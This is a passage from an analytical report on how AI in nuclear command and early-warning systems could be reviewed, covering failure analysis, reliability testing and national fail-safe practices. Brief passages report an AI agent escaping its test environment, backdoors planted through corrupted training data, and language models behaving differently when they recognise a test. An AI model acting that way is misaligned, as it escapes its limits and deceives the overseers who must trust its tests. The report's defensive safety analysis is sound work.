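A second organisation, with its own management and funding, checks the most critical software for deliberate sabotage as well as mistakes. Its staff must not work for the same company as the developers or tell the developers how the tests work, and they must wait at least three years before joining the development team. At the end, they should rebuild the program from its source code and compare it bit for bit with what the developer delivered. This arrangement is much closer to the red teams that the Drell panel wanted in 1990 than to the safety groups it criticised.

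A modern neural network would have difficulty passing this review. The manual requires source code that an auditor can easily understand, even if a machine wrote it. The code that runs a neural network can be short and clear, but the network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers learned from data that no auditor can read. The manual counts data files that affect a weapon system's operation as software, so the requirement would probably apply to those numbers too. The manual also bans programs that can modify their own instructions, which would probably rule out a model that kept learning in service, though one that never changed after training could comply.

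A larger gap is that the rules cover each critical signal from "human intent" to the weapon, but not what led the human to form that intent. Software for planning aircraft missions is exempt from nuclear safety certification because an operator enters the targeting data. The list of covered software does not mention warning sensors. An AI tool that suggested the wrong target, or led a president to believe that missiles were coming, could therefore fall outside these rules. Secret rules for NC3 equipment may fill part of the gap.

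### A warning system has no harmless failure

Suppose a state installs an AI classifier to distinguish missile launches from other sources of heat, hoping to avoid a false alarm like the Soviet one in 1983. When an infrared satellite detects a hot spot, the classifier compares the spot's brightness and movement with examples in its training data. It then labels the spot as a missile or something else, such as a wildfire, a burning gas well or sunlight on clouds, and attaches a confidence score.

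The classifier has no safe way to fail, as a lock does when it fails shut, because silence may mean a missed attack and an alarm may be false. Even a blank screen can mislead officers in a crisis, who might mistake the loss of a satellite feed for the enemy's first move. The people and equipment around the classifier therefore have to be able to cope with a wrong output. There are four main ways to help them do so.

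One safeguard is a channel that works without AI. The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)* recommends running alternative systems in parallel and having procedures for manual intervention. For example, officers could switch to an older, rule-based program that processes the same satellite data. This would help with a fault in the AI classifier but not in the satellite. The officers would also need practice. Bianco and Paul (2024) warn in *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, the report behind the framework, that people who come to depend on a system may lack the skills to manage when it stops working.

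Another measure is to mark AI output. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) argues that decision-makers must at least know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Marking takes little effort, but the label is easily lost when one analyst summarises another's work. Labels also become less useful as AI spreads, because readers learn nothing from a label that appears on every page.

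The strongest protection against a classifier's mistakes is confirmation by a sensor that works on a different physical principle. American warning officers already check infrared satellite detections against radar, a practice known as dual phenomenology. Confirmation takes several more minutes because a missile has to rise above the radar's horizon before the radar can detect it.

AI can undo this protection without anyone noticing. If one program combines the satellite and radar data, a fault in that program can corrupt both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The Department of the Air Force manual describes a similar problem in navigation. If a weapon system uses two independent sources, such as radar and an inertial system, which tracks position by measuring acceleration, the sources themselves may not need independent verification, but the program that combines them would most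 likely need the strictest kind.

The last is to add time, which makes the other three work better. With ten more minutes, a radar can confirm or contradict the satellite, and officers can look at the raw data. The European Leadership Network suggests taking forces off high alert and maintaining reliable hotlines. One panellist quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the report of a roundtable held that February, thought the slowness of human diplomacy can calm a crisis. But waiting conflicts with the "always" half of the always/never requirement, since an attack could destroy missiles in their silos before the leader decides. A state with submarines safely at sea can wait longer.

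### Finding the AI and following it to a decision

No nuclear-armed state appears to have published a procedure for reviewing the AI in its nuclear forces. Older methods of safety engineering and the frameworks that outside specialists have proposed suggest a sensible order for such a review.

Reviewers would start with an inventory. This is a large job, because American NC3 has more than 200 components, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*. The roundtable of February 2026 identified eight areas where AI could enter a nuclear force, and reviewers could use them as a checklist:

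- research and development;
- monitoring and early warning;
- support for decisions;
- war planning;
- communications;
- diagnostics and maintenance;
- force management, such as training and logistics;
- force direction, which at its extreme would mean automated launch.

For each component, the inventory should record what kind of AI it uses. Saltini (2023) explains in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* that the rule-based programs already in nuclear systems do well when inputs are predictable. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, can handle a much wider range of tasks, but its answers are hard to explain. Reviewers can read the rules in a rule-based program, but they have to rely far more on tests to check a deep learning model.

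Indirect inputs are harder to find. The classifier would appear in a procurement budget, but the chatbot that an analyst used to translate an intercepted message probably would not. Neither would the AI that a commercial satellite company uses to choose which images to send first. Reviewers would have to question suppliers and interview analysts about the tools they really use. Analysts will hold back if an honest answer could get them into trouble, so the interviews should probably be confidential.

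The next step is to trace each item to the people who act on it. The Department of the Air Force already requires this for launch signals, where the office in charge of a weapon system must list every component between the human decision and the weapon, how each could affect the signal, and what protects it. A reviewer of AI would do the same for the path from the sensor to the president.

The classifier's label goes to the warning officers, as the designers intended. It might also go to a combined display at another headquarters, where nobody knows how the tool works, and to an intelligence database that analysts consult weeks later. If engineers use that database to train the next version, the training data could include the current version's mistakes. The unplanned uses deserve the most attention because nobody designed safeguards for them.

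Tracing also shows whether a tool is as low-risk as it appears. Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out seems harmless while only mechanics use it. If a commander's readiness reports begin to draw on it, it could affect how long a leader thinks he can safely wait. The roundtable report warns against this sort of "function creep".

### Two ways to look for unsafe outputs

Once the reviewers know where an output goes, they can ask how it might do harm. Engineers have long done this with fault trees, which start with a bad outcome and work backwards through its possible causes. The analyst joins causes with an AND gate if all of them must occur to produce the outcome, and with an OR gate if any one of them is enough.

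For the classifier, the bad outcome might be that the warning centre reports, with high confidence, an attack that isn't happening. Three failures would have to coincide:

- the classifier labels harmless heat as missiles;
- no other sensor contradicts it in time;
- the officers accept the label.

An AND gate joins these failures, and OR gates below each one join its possible causes. The label could be wrong because the light was unlike anything in the training data, because an enemy had corrupted that data, or because the satellite's sensor had aged. The radar might be under repair. The officers might be exhausted or trust the tool because it had been right for years.

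The reviewers then look for causes that appear on more than one branch. A single software update might change both the classifier and the program that matches satellite reports to radar tracks. The first two safeguards could then fail together, and the officers would see the same mistake in two sources. The reviewers also need a second tree for a missed attack.

Fault trees work best for parts that either function or break, but a classifier can contribute to a disaster while working as its designers intended. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, for such problems. It treats an organisation and its machines as controllers that give instructions and receive feedback. Analysts look for unsafe control actions, which are instructions or reports that would be dangerous in some circumstances, whether or not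 anything has broken.

They begin by naming the losses to prevent, here a nuclear war started by mistake and a failure to respond to a real attack. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For every action in the diagram, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe, and finally they work out what could bring each one about. Applied to the report that warning officers make to their superiors, the four look like this:

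- **The action is missing.** The classifier has filtered a real launch off the screen, so the officers report nothing.
- **Someone takes it when they shouldn't.** The officers misread a confidence score and report an attack.
- **It comes at the wrong time.** They report high confidence before any radar could have detected a missile.
- **It stops too soon or lasts too long.** They withdraw the report, but one command post doesn't hear of it and keeps its forces on alert.

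A score is easy to misread. Suppose the classifier flags 98 percent of missiles and wrongly flags 2 percent of other hot spots. If its test data contained equal numbers of each, 98 percent of the spots it flagged in testing were missiles. In service, perhaps only one hot spot in 1,000 is a missile. Out of 100,000 spots, the classifier would flag 98 of the 100 missiles and 1,998 of the 99,900 other spots, so fewer than 5 percent of its alarms would be real. An officer who took 98 percent for the chance of an attack would be badly wrong, even though the software was performing as it had in testing. Nobody would install a classifier this crude, but the same arithmetic applies to better ones.

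Norway told Russia about a 1995 rocket launch weeks in advance, but the notice didn't reach the radar crews. A fault tree for the classifier would probably miss this failure, because a perfect classifier would have correctly labelled the object a rocket. An STPA diagram should reveal the missing link, because the analysts have to ask what each crew needs to know and who tells them.

STPA has drawbacks too. It gives no probabilities, and it can produce so many scenarios that analysts overlook the serious ones. The diagram is only as accurate as the analysts' knowledge of how people really work, which may differ from the official procedure. I expect a fault tree to find shared causes faster, and STPA to be worth the extra labour wherever people have to interpret an AI system's output.

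### Suppliers, updates and access

The reviewers next examine where the classifier came from. Because no real examples of a nuclear attack exist, its developers would probably have to simulate one, and the classifier would learn any mistakes in the simulation. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that corrupted training data or altered code can plant a hidden back door, which may go unnoticed because large models are opaque. Reviewers therefore need a record of who supplied each dataset and who could change it.

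Existing rules on suppliers fit AI badly. The Department of the Air Force bars ready-made software from nuclear weapon systems unless its source code is available for full review. It also wants developers to buy their programming tools without revealing the purpose to the seller, so that nobody can insert malicious code. Only a few companies make the most capable AI models. Most of them keep the models' inner workings secret, and they usually know when a defence ministry is the customer.

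Updates are another problem because commercial developers revise their models often, and each revision can change a model's behavior. The Air Force manual forbids rapid, continuous updating of the software most critical to nuclear safety because this would bypass the independent checkers. Less critical software may change often, but only if it cannot send data to the critical software. A review could apply the same rule to the classifier by freezing it between checks and preventing frequently updated tools from sending it data.

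Access rights became a more pressing concern in 2026, when several AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) acted outside the limits set for them. The European Leadership Network cites an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and reached outside computer systems. It says the breach shows why assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, but does not show that a language model could penetrate nuclear command.

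A classifier that only labels hot spots cannot escape its containment. But OpenAI failed to contain its own agent, which it knew far better than a defence ministry would know a model it had bought. Reviewers should therefore ask what a tool could reach if it misbehaved, and then test the barriers meant to stop it. The maintenance agent that the Air Force sought for the Minuteman III, for example, would draw on some 60 systems. If it could only read copies of their records, it could not alter the originals, whatever it tried.

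### Override, responsibility and the next review

An override can fail because the switch doesn't work or because nobody uses it. Engineers can check the switch in an afternoon, but reviewers would have to test the officers by feeding them wrong labels during a realistic drill and counting how many they reject. The reviewers should mix in correct labels, because officers who reject everything will miss a real attack. The Federation of American Scientists wants such tests to resemble real use as closely as possible, with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

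The reviewers would then turn the classifier off and see whether the officers can still assess a warning in the roughly three minutes Blair thought they would have. If they can't, the state depends on the classifier, even if its policy requires human control.

The review next examines who is responsible for the classifier. Somebody on duty needs the authority to switch it off without asking permission, and somebody more senior must answer for the decision to install it. A named official should also choose how sensitive it is, because balancing false alarms against missed attacks is a policy decision as well as an engineering one. Under the European Leadership Network's framework, states would hold individuals responsible for errors caused by relying too heavily on technology. This could backfire if the blame fell on the officer at the screen, because officers who expect punishment for overruling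 a machine that turns out to be right will learn to agree with it.

Finally, the reviewers decide what would trigger another review. The Department of the Air Force calls for new verification when engineers move critical software to a different processor or rebuild it with different tools, even if the program stays the same. Its safety office can also order new checks when many small changes have built up. For the classifier, the triggers should include retraining, a new satellite, a new use for its output and any near miss. They should also include changes outside the system, such as a rival's new missile with an unfamiliar exhaust plume. A fixed date for the next review is still necessary, because people may not notice a gradual change.

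### Three proposals and the question of a pass mark

The three main public proposals differ in how they would decide whether a system is safe enough. The European Leadership Network's framework is the broadest. It covers AI, autonomous weapons and drones, attacks on satellites, cyber operations, deepfakes and quantum technologies, and how they might interact. It sorts the risks into those from the technology, those from the people using it and those that affect relations between states. For each risk it offers guardrails, such as training, regular assessments or public pledges, and open questions a government can use to examine itself.

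Bianco and Paul intend the guardrails for discussion with the United States, Britain and France, and the questions for states less willing to adopt such measures. The questions have the advantage that a government could answer them in secret, without conceding anything to a rival. The framework also recommends periodic fail-safe reviews and includes a question about how each review uses the findings of the last. But many of the questions set no standard that an answer could fail to meet. For example, a ministry asked how robust its backup systems are can reply that they are very robust.

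The Federation of American Scientists proposes a narrower framework that is easier to test. It would focus on confident but false model outputs, excessive trust by users, and information security. It would include tests on data like those the models would process in service, and mock attacks by specialists on both the software and its operators. Several defence and nuclear agencies would write the framework, and the Pentagon's chief AI office would apply it with Strategic Command. Strategic Command would therefore be judging equipment that it uses and may want, the same conflict of interest that the Drell panel found in the old safety groups. The proposal also sets no passing score.

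Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a pass mark borrowed from civil nuclear power. Early American reactor rules listed the safety equipment that a plant must have. After a 1975 study estimated the probability of various accidents, regulators gradually began to set targets for results as well. By 1986 their benchmark was less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. The regulator explains targets for results with the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a ripcord or an automatic device.

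Saltini and Pan suggest that states could agree to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below, for example, one in ten million per year. Each state could then choose its mix of AI, older software and people. Saltini and Pan criticise the promise to keep a human in the loop because it requires human involvement without requiring that the involvement be effective.

Analysts would use event trees to check a system against the target. An event tree starts with a first error and works forwards, while a fault tree starts with a disaster and works backwards. For the classifier, the event tree might start with a false detection of many missiles, then branch on whether a backup system corrects the error and whether officers check the original data. Analysts would multiply the probabilities along the path where every safeguard fails, then add up the results for all the possible first errors.

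If the classifier made such an error once in ten years, the system would meet the target only if the remaining safeguards all failed together no more than one time in a million. In 1983 the main safeguard was Petrov, who thought the odds of a real attack were about even. Rare software failures are difficult to measure, and it is also hard to see how anyone could show that a group of frightened people would catch the error so reliably.

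Saltini and Pan accept much of this. They acknowledge that the method handles human and organisational failings poorly, so they would keep several layers of safeguards. They also concede that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show that a promise of human control is not enough.

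Their broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, may be more practical than the number. Reviewers could compare the warning system with and without the classifier, using the same officers, sensors and scenarios. They could see whether the officers reject fewer false alarms when the classifier is on, even without knowing the absolute risk of war. Such a comparison could justify removing the classifier, but a good result would be weak evidence about errors too rare to appear in the trial.

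## What testing can and cannot show about rare failures

A nuclear attack is so unlikely on any given day that even an excellent warning system will raise mostly false alarms. Reviewers can work out how much an alarm means with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

chance of an attack, given an alarm = (chance of an attack × chance of detecting it) ÷ chance of an alarm from any cause

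Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. These numbers are invented, and the false alarm rate is optimistic, since the American system produced two false warnings within a week in June 1980. Over 100 million days, the sensor would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm signaled an attack would therefore be only about 1 percent.

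If a second sensor of the same quality were added and failed independently of the first, both would raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 10,000 × 10,000 days, or once in the whole 100 million days. Both would detect about 98 of the 100 attacks, so a double alarm would be real about 99 percent of the time.

Suppose instead that the same AI component processes the data from both sensors, and that the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms. There would then be about 5,000 false double alarms, and the chance that a double alarm was real would fall to about 2 percent.

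| Source of the alarm | Real alarms in 100 million days | False alarms in 100 million days | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | about 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 98 | 1 | about 99% |
| Two sensors that share an AI component | 98 | 5,000 | about 2% |

Even a much smaller overlap would greatly weaken the second sensor's value as confirmation. If it repeated only one in a hundred of the first sensor's false alarms, an alarm from both would mean roughly even odds of an attack. Su and colleagues explain that "launch under attack", American officials' term for the option of firing before enemy warheads land, is supposed to rely on evidence from multiple independent sensors.

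The answer also depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, which nobody can measure. If a crisis leads a leader to put that day's chance at one in a thousand, the single sensor's alarm raises it to 91 percent. A false intelligence report that moved the leader's estimate from one in a million to one in a thousand would therefore do as much to make a false alarm believable as a second sensor would, without any change to the warning system.

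### Three million trials

A reviewer would have to establish the sensor's false-alarm rate by testing. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, its chance of getting through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when n × p is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for judging reports of operations on more than 30 patients with no complications. For example, 300 operations without a death are still compatible with a death rate of one in a hundred.

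A tester therefore needs about three million trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in a million trials. Even confirming the example's false-alarm rate of once in 10,000 days would take 30,000 days, or 82 years, of live operation without a false alarm.

Three million trials are enough only if there are no failures. A system that fails once in two million trials, half the allowed rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing three million without a failure. A fairer test would allow a few failures but require more trials. The formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, gives about 7.7 million for this case.

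The 1968 safety limits for American warheads are at least as demanding. To confirm by testing alone that an accident has less than a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a warhead, engineers would have to burn or crash about three million of them. Confirming the limit for normal storage, one in a billion per warhead lifetime, would take about three billion lifetimes. The 1990 report for the House Armed Services Committee also reproduces a third limit. If the explosive went off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT could be no more than one in a million. The design of the nuclear parts had to ensure this without a safety device.

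Engineers made the accident limit manageable by dividing it between two strong links. By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 tests without a failure can support a one-in-a-thousand claim for each link. If the links fail independently, 6,000 tests in total can therefore support a one-in-a-million claim that would otherwise require three million. The panel saw "nothing magic" in figures such as one in a million, and thought it most important to be confident of having met them.

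### Why software is harder to divide up

Software fails when an input exposes a mistake that was there from the start, not because it wears out. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, examined whether testing could establish extremely low failure rates for life-critical software. Its main example was flight control, but it listed the arming of nuclear warheads among the applications where the question mattered. Suppose a program must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If it only just met that standard, it would run for more than a million years, on average, before a tester saw it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

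Fixing faults as they appear improves a program, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often are found and fixed first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reported tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

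Software can copy the strong links by running three versions of a program, written by separate teams, and accepting the answer that at least two of them give. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that using different versions helps, but much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail.

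Testing also cannot show whether the versions fail independently enough. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two particular versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they really do so once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure, and the testers would think the system was about 300 times safer than it was. Two AI models from different companies could have the same problem if both had learned from similar simulations of an attack.

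According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who knows only that a program has run for a certain time without failing should give it even odds of running that long again without failing. By this rule, a warning program that has gone ten years without a false alarm has an even chance of raising one in the next ten. Other evidence, such as a simple design or the record of very similar products, can justify more confidence, but a reviewer must then defend that evidence too.

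A serious objection to this argument comes from Butler and Finelli themselves, who allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. They calculate that a program that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 16 days of testing to meet the one-in-a-billion standard. A tool that assesses possible nuclear attacks might qualify, because signals that look like an attack are rare. Testing it on three million simulated signals, at a tenth of a second each, would take three and a half days.

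Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They also said readers had wrongly credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show. But they still thought their basic message was valid, because the doubt is now about the quality of the simulation and the method for deciding which answers are correct, rather than the length of the test.

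### What AI makes worse

That doubt is especially large for nuclear warning, where nearly every example of an attack has to come from a simulation. The 3/n rule works only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions the system will face in use. A developer could generate three million test cases by varying the weather and flight paths in ten imagined attacks. If the real attack followed an eleventh plan, those cases would provide very little evidence of how the system would perform.

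Conditions also change after the test. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on AI in safety-critical roles such as driving, notes that counting miles is an impractical way to show that catastrophes are rare enough, and that failure rates may depend on the environment. Developers of self-driving cars can at least collect more data on the road. For a nuclear classifier, like the one that labels hot spots, the most important conditions are those of a severe crisis, when satellites may be damaged and forces may move in ways nobody has seen in peacetime.

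*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) defines reliability as dependable performance over a stated period and under stated conditions, and notes that average accuracy on a benchmark measures only capability. A tester who reports 99.9 percent accuracy on last year's satellite images has therefore not yet made a claim about how reliable the system would be in a war.

The 3/n rule assumes random inputs, but an enemy can choose them. An enemy who found one pattern that fooled the classifier could send it repeatedly, so a classifier that failed once in a million random cases might fail every time during an attack.

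Updates can invalidate earlier test results, and *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing commercial AI, warns that suppliers may make them without announcing them. Littlewood and Strigini had noted a similar problem in ordinary software, where a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it fixes. Unless engineers can show that a change could not affect the behaviour they tested, they should restart their count of tests from zero.

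Language models are also hard to test because they may behave differently if they recognise a test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers this problem and the simpler one that a test may have too few prompts to reveal rare failures. Kaur's main example is a set of 520 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A model that gave a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand would have a 59 percent chance of passing the whole set, and a model that did so half as often would have a 77 percent chance, so a pass does little to distinguish between them.

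Kaur does not dismiss such tests. If a model causes harm once in a hundred prompts, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5 percent chance of missing it. For much rarer harms, a single failure is far more informative than a clean record. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a model fails once in 100,000 prompts or once in 200,000. One failure in 520 prompts nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while 520 clean answers lower them by less than a third of one percent. This is a good reason to record every near miss.

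### How Strategic Command estimates reliability

The military already calculates the reliability of its nuclear forces, and a document released under the Freedom of Information Act shows some of its methods. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines this document, a June 2020 Strategic Command instruction on testing nuclear weapon systems. Peter Hayes directs the Nautilus Institute, the research group that obtained it, and is not the Hays who wrote *On the Precipice*.

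The instruction defines weapon system reliability as the probability that a warhead will detonate at its target, leaving aside enemy action. It also requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and carry it out in time, but leaves that figure out of both weapon system reliability and the calculation of how much damage a strike would do. Hayes gives an example with invented numbers. If a missile works 90 percent of the time and its crew receives and carries out the order 85 percent of the time, the chance of success is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5 percent, rather than the 90 percent a planner would expect from looking only at the missile.

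Hayes has other complaints about the method. Each service may choose its own way of calculating the crew figure, subject to Strategic Command's approval. The instruction grades some radio links by colour (green at 99 percent connectivity, red below 96 percent) but does not explain how a poor grade should change the estimate for the whole system. The instruction also has no measures for AI, such as rates of false alarms and missed detections, resistance to deceptive inputs, or failures that could affect missiles, submarines and bombers at once.

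His deeper objection is that peacetime tests are a poor guide to nuclear war. He cites a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, who argued that connections would come and go as an attack destroyed some equipment and crews switched to backups, so a single probability would mean little. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months, and offered this as a sign that the system was reliable. By the 3/n rule, 27 months without a loss of contact shows only that such losses happen less often than about once every nine months in peacetime.

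Hayes fears that figures like these could give a president false confidence and make the use of nuclear weapons more likely. That is conjecture, and keeping the crew figure separate would do no harm if planners later combined the two. The values are secret, and Strategic Command may have revised the instruction since 2020. His criticism of the missing AI measures is better supported. The calculation also leaves a gap on the "never" side of the always/never requirement. It starts from a valid order, so it gives no probability that the president issued that order because of a false warning.

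### Working within the limits

Confirmation by a sensor that uses different physics is still the best protection against errors of measurement, but it increases the chance of missing an attack. In the example, a system that requires both sensors to agree misses about two attacks in a hundred, while a single sensor misses one. There may also be no time to confirm a warning. Su and colleagues report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds in May 2025 to judge whether an Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Two sensors can also agree about an object, such as the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, without showing its purpose.

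Engineers can also limit what an AI error can affect. For instance, a small conventional program could let the classifier add a label to a hot spot but never delete a radar track or change the threshold for an alarm. Engineers could try to prove mathematically that the program enforces this rule for every possible input, which no number of trials could show. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example of a provable property: an output appears only when two modules agree. They warn that a proof applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real one. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. A proof also cannot limit how much the label sways the officer who reads it.

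A third approach is to run the AI in parallel without giving it any authority. The classifier would receive live data and record its answers, but the officers would not see those answers and would keep using the existing system. This would replace many simulated inputs with real ones, and would show how the classifier performs with ageing sensors and in unusual weather. Test missiles, space rockets and conventional missiles would give it real launches to detect. A parallel trial is a good way to reject a bad tool, but approving a good one this way would be slow. Five years without a false alarm would show only that false alarms come less often than about once in 20 months, far short of the once in 27 years in the example.

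Reviewers can learn more from each test if they search for failures deliberately. In Kaur's calculation, a red team would break a dangerous model nine times in ten and a safe one only once in ten. If that team tries once and fails, the result is about as strong evidence of safety as 4,400 prompts that produce no harm, when the harm being tested for occurs once in a thousand prompts. These rates are illustrative, and nobody knows them for a nuclear warning tool. A team that could break every model, safe or dangerous, would provide no evidence about whether a model is safe.

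Supporters of AI can fairly reply that the existing system also fails, and that the new tool only has to be better. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise the chance that the single sensor's alarm was real from about 1 percent to 9 percent. No public trial appears to have measured such an improvement in a nuclear warning system, but a trial would be feasible for the minor false detections that officers routinely dismiss. If the old software produced a thousand of these a month and the new classifier a hundred, running both in parallel for a few weeks would establish the difference.

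Passing the trial would not show that the classifier also makes fewer of the rare errors that reach a president, since those may have different causes. Until there is evidence about those errors, it is safer to use the classifier to help officers sort routine detections, with the older program's alarms still on the screen.

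## Reviews in other nuclear-armed states and the case made for them

As far as is publicly known, none of the other eight nuclear-armed states has let independent reviewers examine all its nuclear safeguards together. France and Britain say they check their own safeguards continuously. For China, India and Pakistan, the best public evidence comes from workshops that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and its partners have held since October 2024 with officials, retired officers and academics. The organisers published an agreed summary of each workshop, but the summaries need to be read with some care because the organisers campaign for reviews and seldom identify who expressed a view.

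### France

France describes its arrangements most openly. Its Defence Code sets out *contrôle gouvernemental*, or government control, which is a set of rules meant to ensure that only the president can launch a nuclear strike. The rules separate the execution chain of command from the security chain. People in the execution chain operate the weapons and would carry out the president's order. People in the security chain guard the weapons and check that nobody can use them without that order. A special unit of the gendarmerie, France's militarised police, does some of the checking. According to NTI's *European Leadership Network–France Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), the unit is outside the control of the chief of staff, so an officer who finds a fault need not report it to the commander whom it would embarrass. Staff also report problems too small to count as incidents if they could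 set off a chain of events.

The government revises the rules by decree. It issued one in February 2024 in response to weaknesses in critical computer systems, and another in April 2025 that tightened control over subcontractors. Both changes could help with AI, much of which would reach the forces in contractors' software, but neither NTI nor Berghofer describes the decrees as addressing AI.

French members of Parliament can question the minister of the armed forces and the chief of staff about the system, although the details are secret. French officials at the workshop were surprised to learn that such questioning is unusual elsewhere. They saw no immediate need for an independent review, or even for a review of their review mechanisms.

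The French system keeps its two chains separate, a separation the American safety groups lacked when the Drell panel criticised them. However, it does not let outsiders ask whether the chains share a weakness, such as software from the same source. French officials seem unsure whether other states could copy the system. NTI reports that they thought it could be a model, while Berghofer writes that French officials and experts consider it specific to France and tend to reject the term "fail-safe".

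### Britain

Ronald Oxburgh, then the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser, led a review of British nuclear weapons safety, which the government published in 1992. Britain was preparing to deploy the same Trident II missile that had worried the Drell panel. Berghofer found no other public trace of the safety group behind the report.

The UK's main review body today is the Strategic Systems Performance Assessment and Analysis Group. The fullest public account of it is a 2016 blog post by John Gower, a retired rear admiral who oversaw the deterrent at the Ministry of Defence. NTI's *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) quotes him at length. From 2008 to 2014 he was responsible for an annual report on the vulnerabilities of the whole deterrent, including its infrastructure, operations and processes. He was confident that the group identified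 every weakness and was independent of policy, but it worked for him, and he was in charge of the deterrent it assessed.

British officials told the workshop that the United States also independently reviews their fail-safe arrangements every year under the two countries' 1958 defence agreement. No other nuclear-armed state is publicly known to accept such a review. The American reviewers have no careers in Britain to protect, but the United States supplies the Trident missile, so both countries could overlook the same flaws. The officials could not confirm in an unclassified setting how much the British process covers, so it is unclear whether anyone examines the information that would reach a prime minister in a crisis.

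Lord Browne, a former defence secretary who is now NTI's vice-chair, asked in the House of Lords on 6 March 2023 whether the government planned a review like the American one. The government has announced no such review. In October 2024 its officials opposed one, arguing that the United States has many nuclear weapon systems and no regular comprehensive review, while Britain has one system and reviews it all the time. They conceded that an outside panel could in theory "review the reviewers", but feared that it would duplicate existing work.

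Their argument from simplicity has since weakened. Berghofer notes that Britain's 2025 defence review brought back an airborne nuclear role, which adds aircraft, crews and bases to check. Parliament cannot easily judge the rest of the argument, because ministers cannot tell it anything about how the reviews work. British officials were cautiously interested in changing that.

### China and the trouble with the word

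"Fail-safe" does not translate easily into Chinese, and the choice of words would affect what a Chinese review covered. NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) lists several definitions that participants compared at the first Beijing workshop in October 2024. One of them, "management of the consequences of nuclear weapons accidents", would cover only what is done after an accident. The participants preferred military language to academic terms because political and military leaders would have to understand and approve the idea.

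Zhu Junwei, director of American studies at the Grandview Institution, the Beijing research group that hosted the workshop, has compared seventeen possible Chinese translations of "failsafe". The most literal is *guzhang anquan*, an official engineering term since 2003. Zhu (2025) explains in *A Preliminary Discussion of Chinese Translations of “Nuclear Failsafe”* that *guzhang* usually refers to a machine breakdown and leaves out human error, poor management and bad policy. A leader who orders a launch because of a false warning may be using equipment that works perfectly, so a review under this name could omit mistaken use, the danger that AI increases most. The usual Russian translation has a similar problem, because it contains an adjective that ordinarily means "trouble-free" and so loses the idea that the system may fail and must do so harmlessly.

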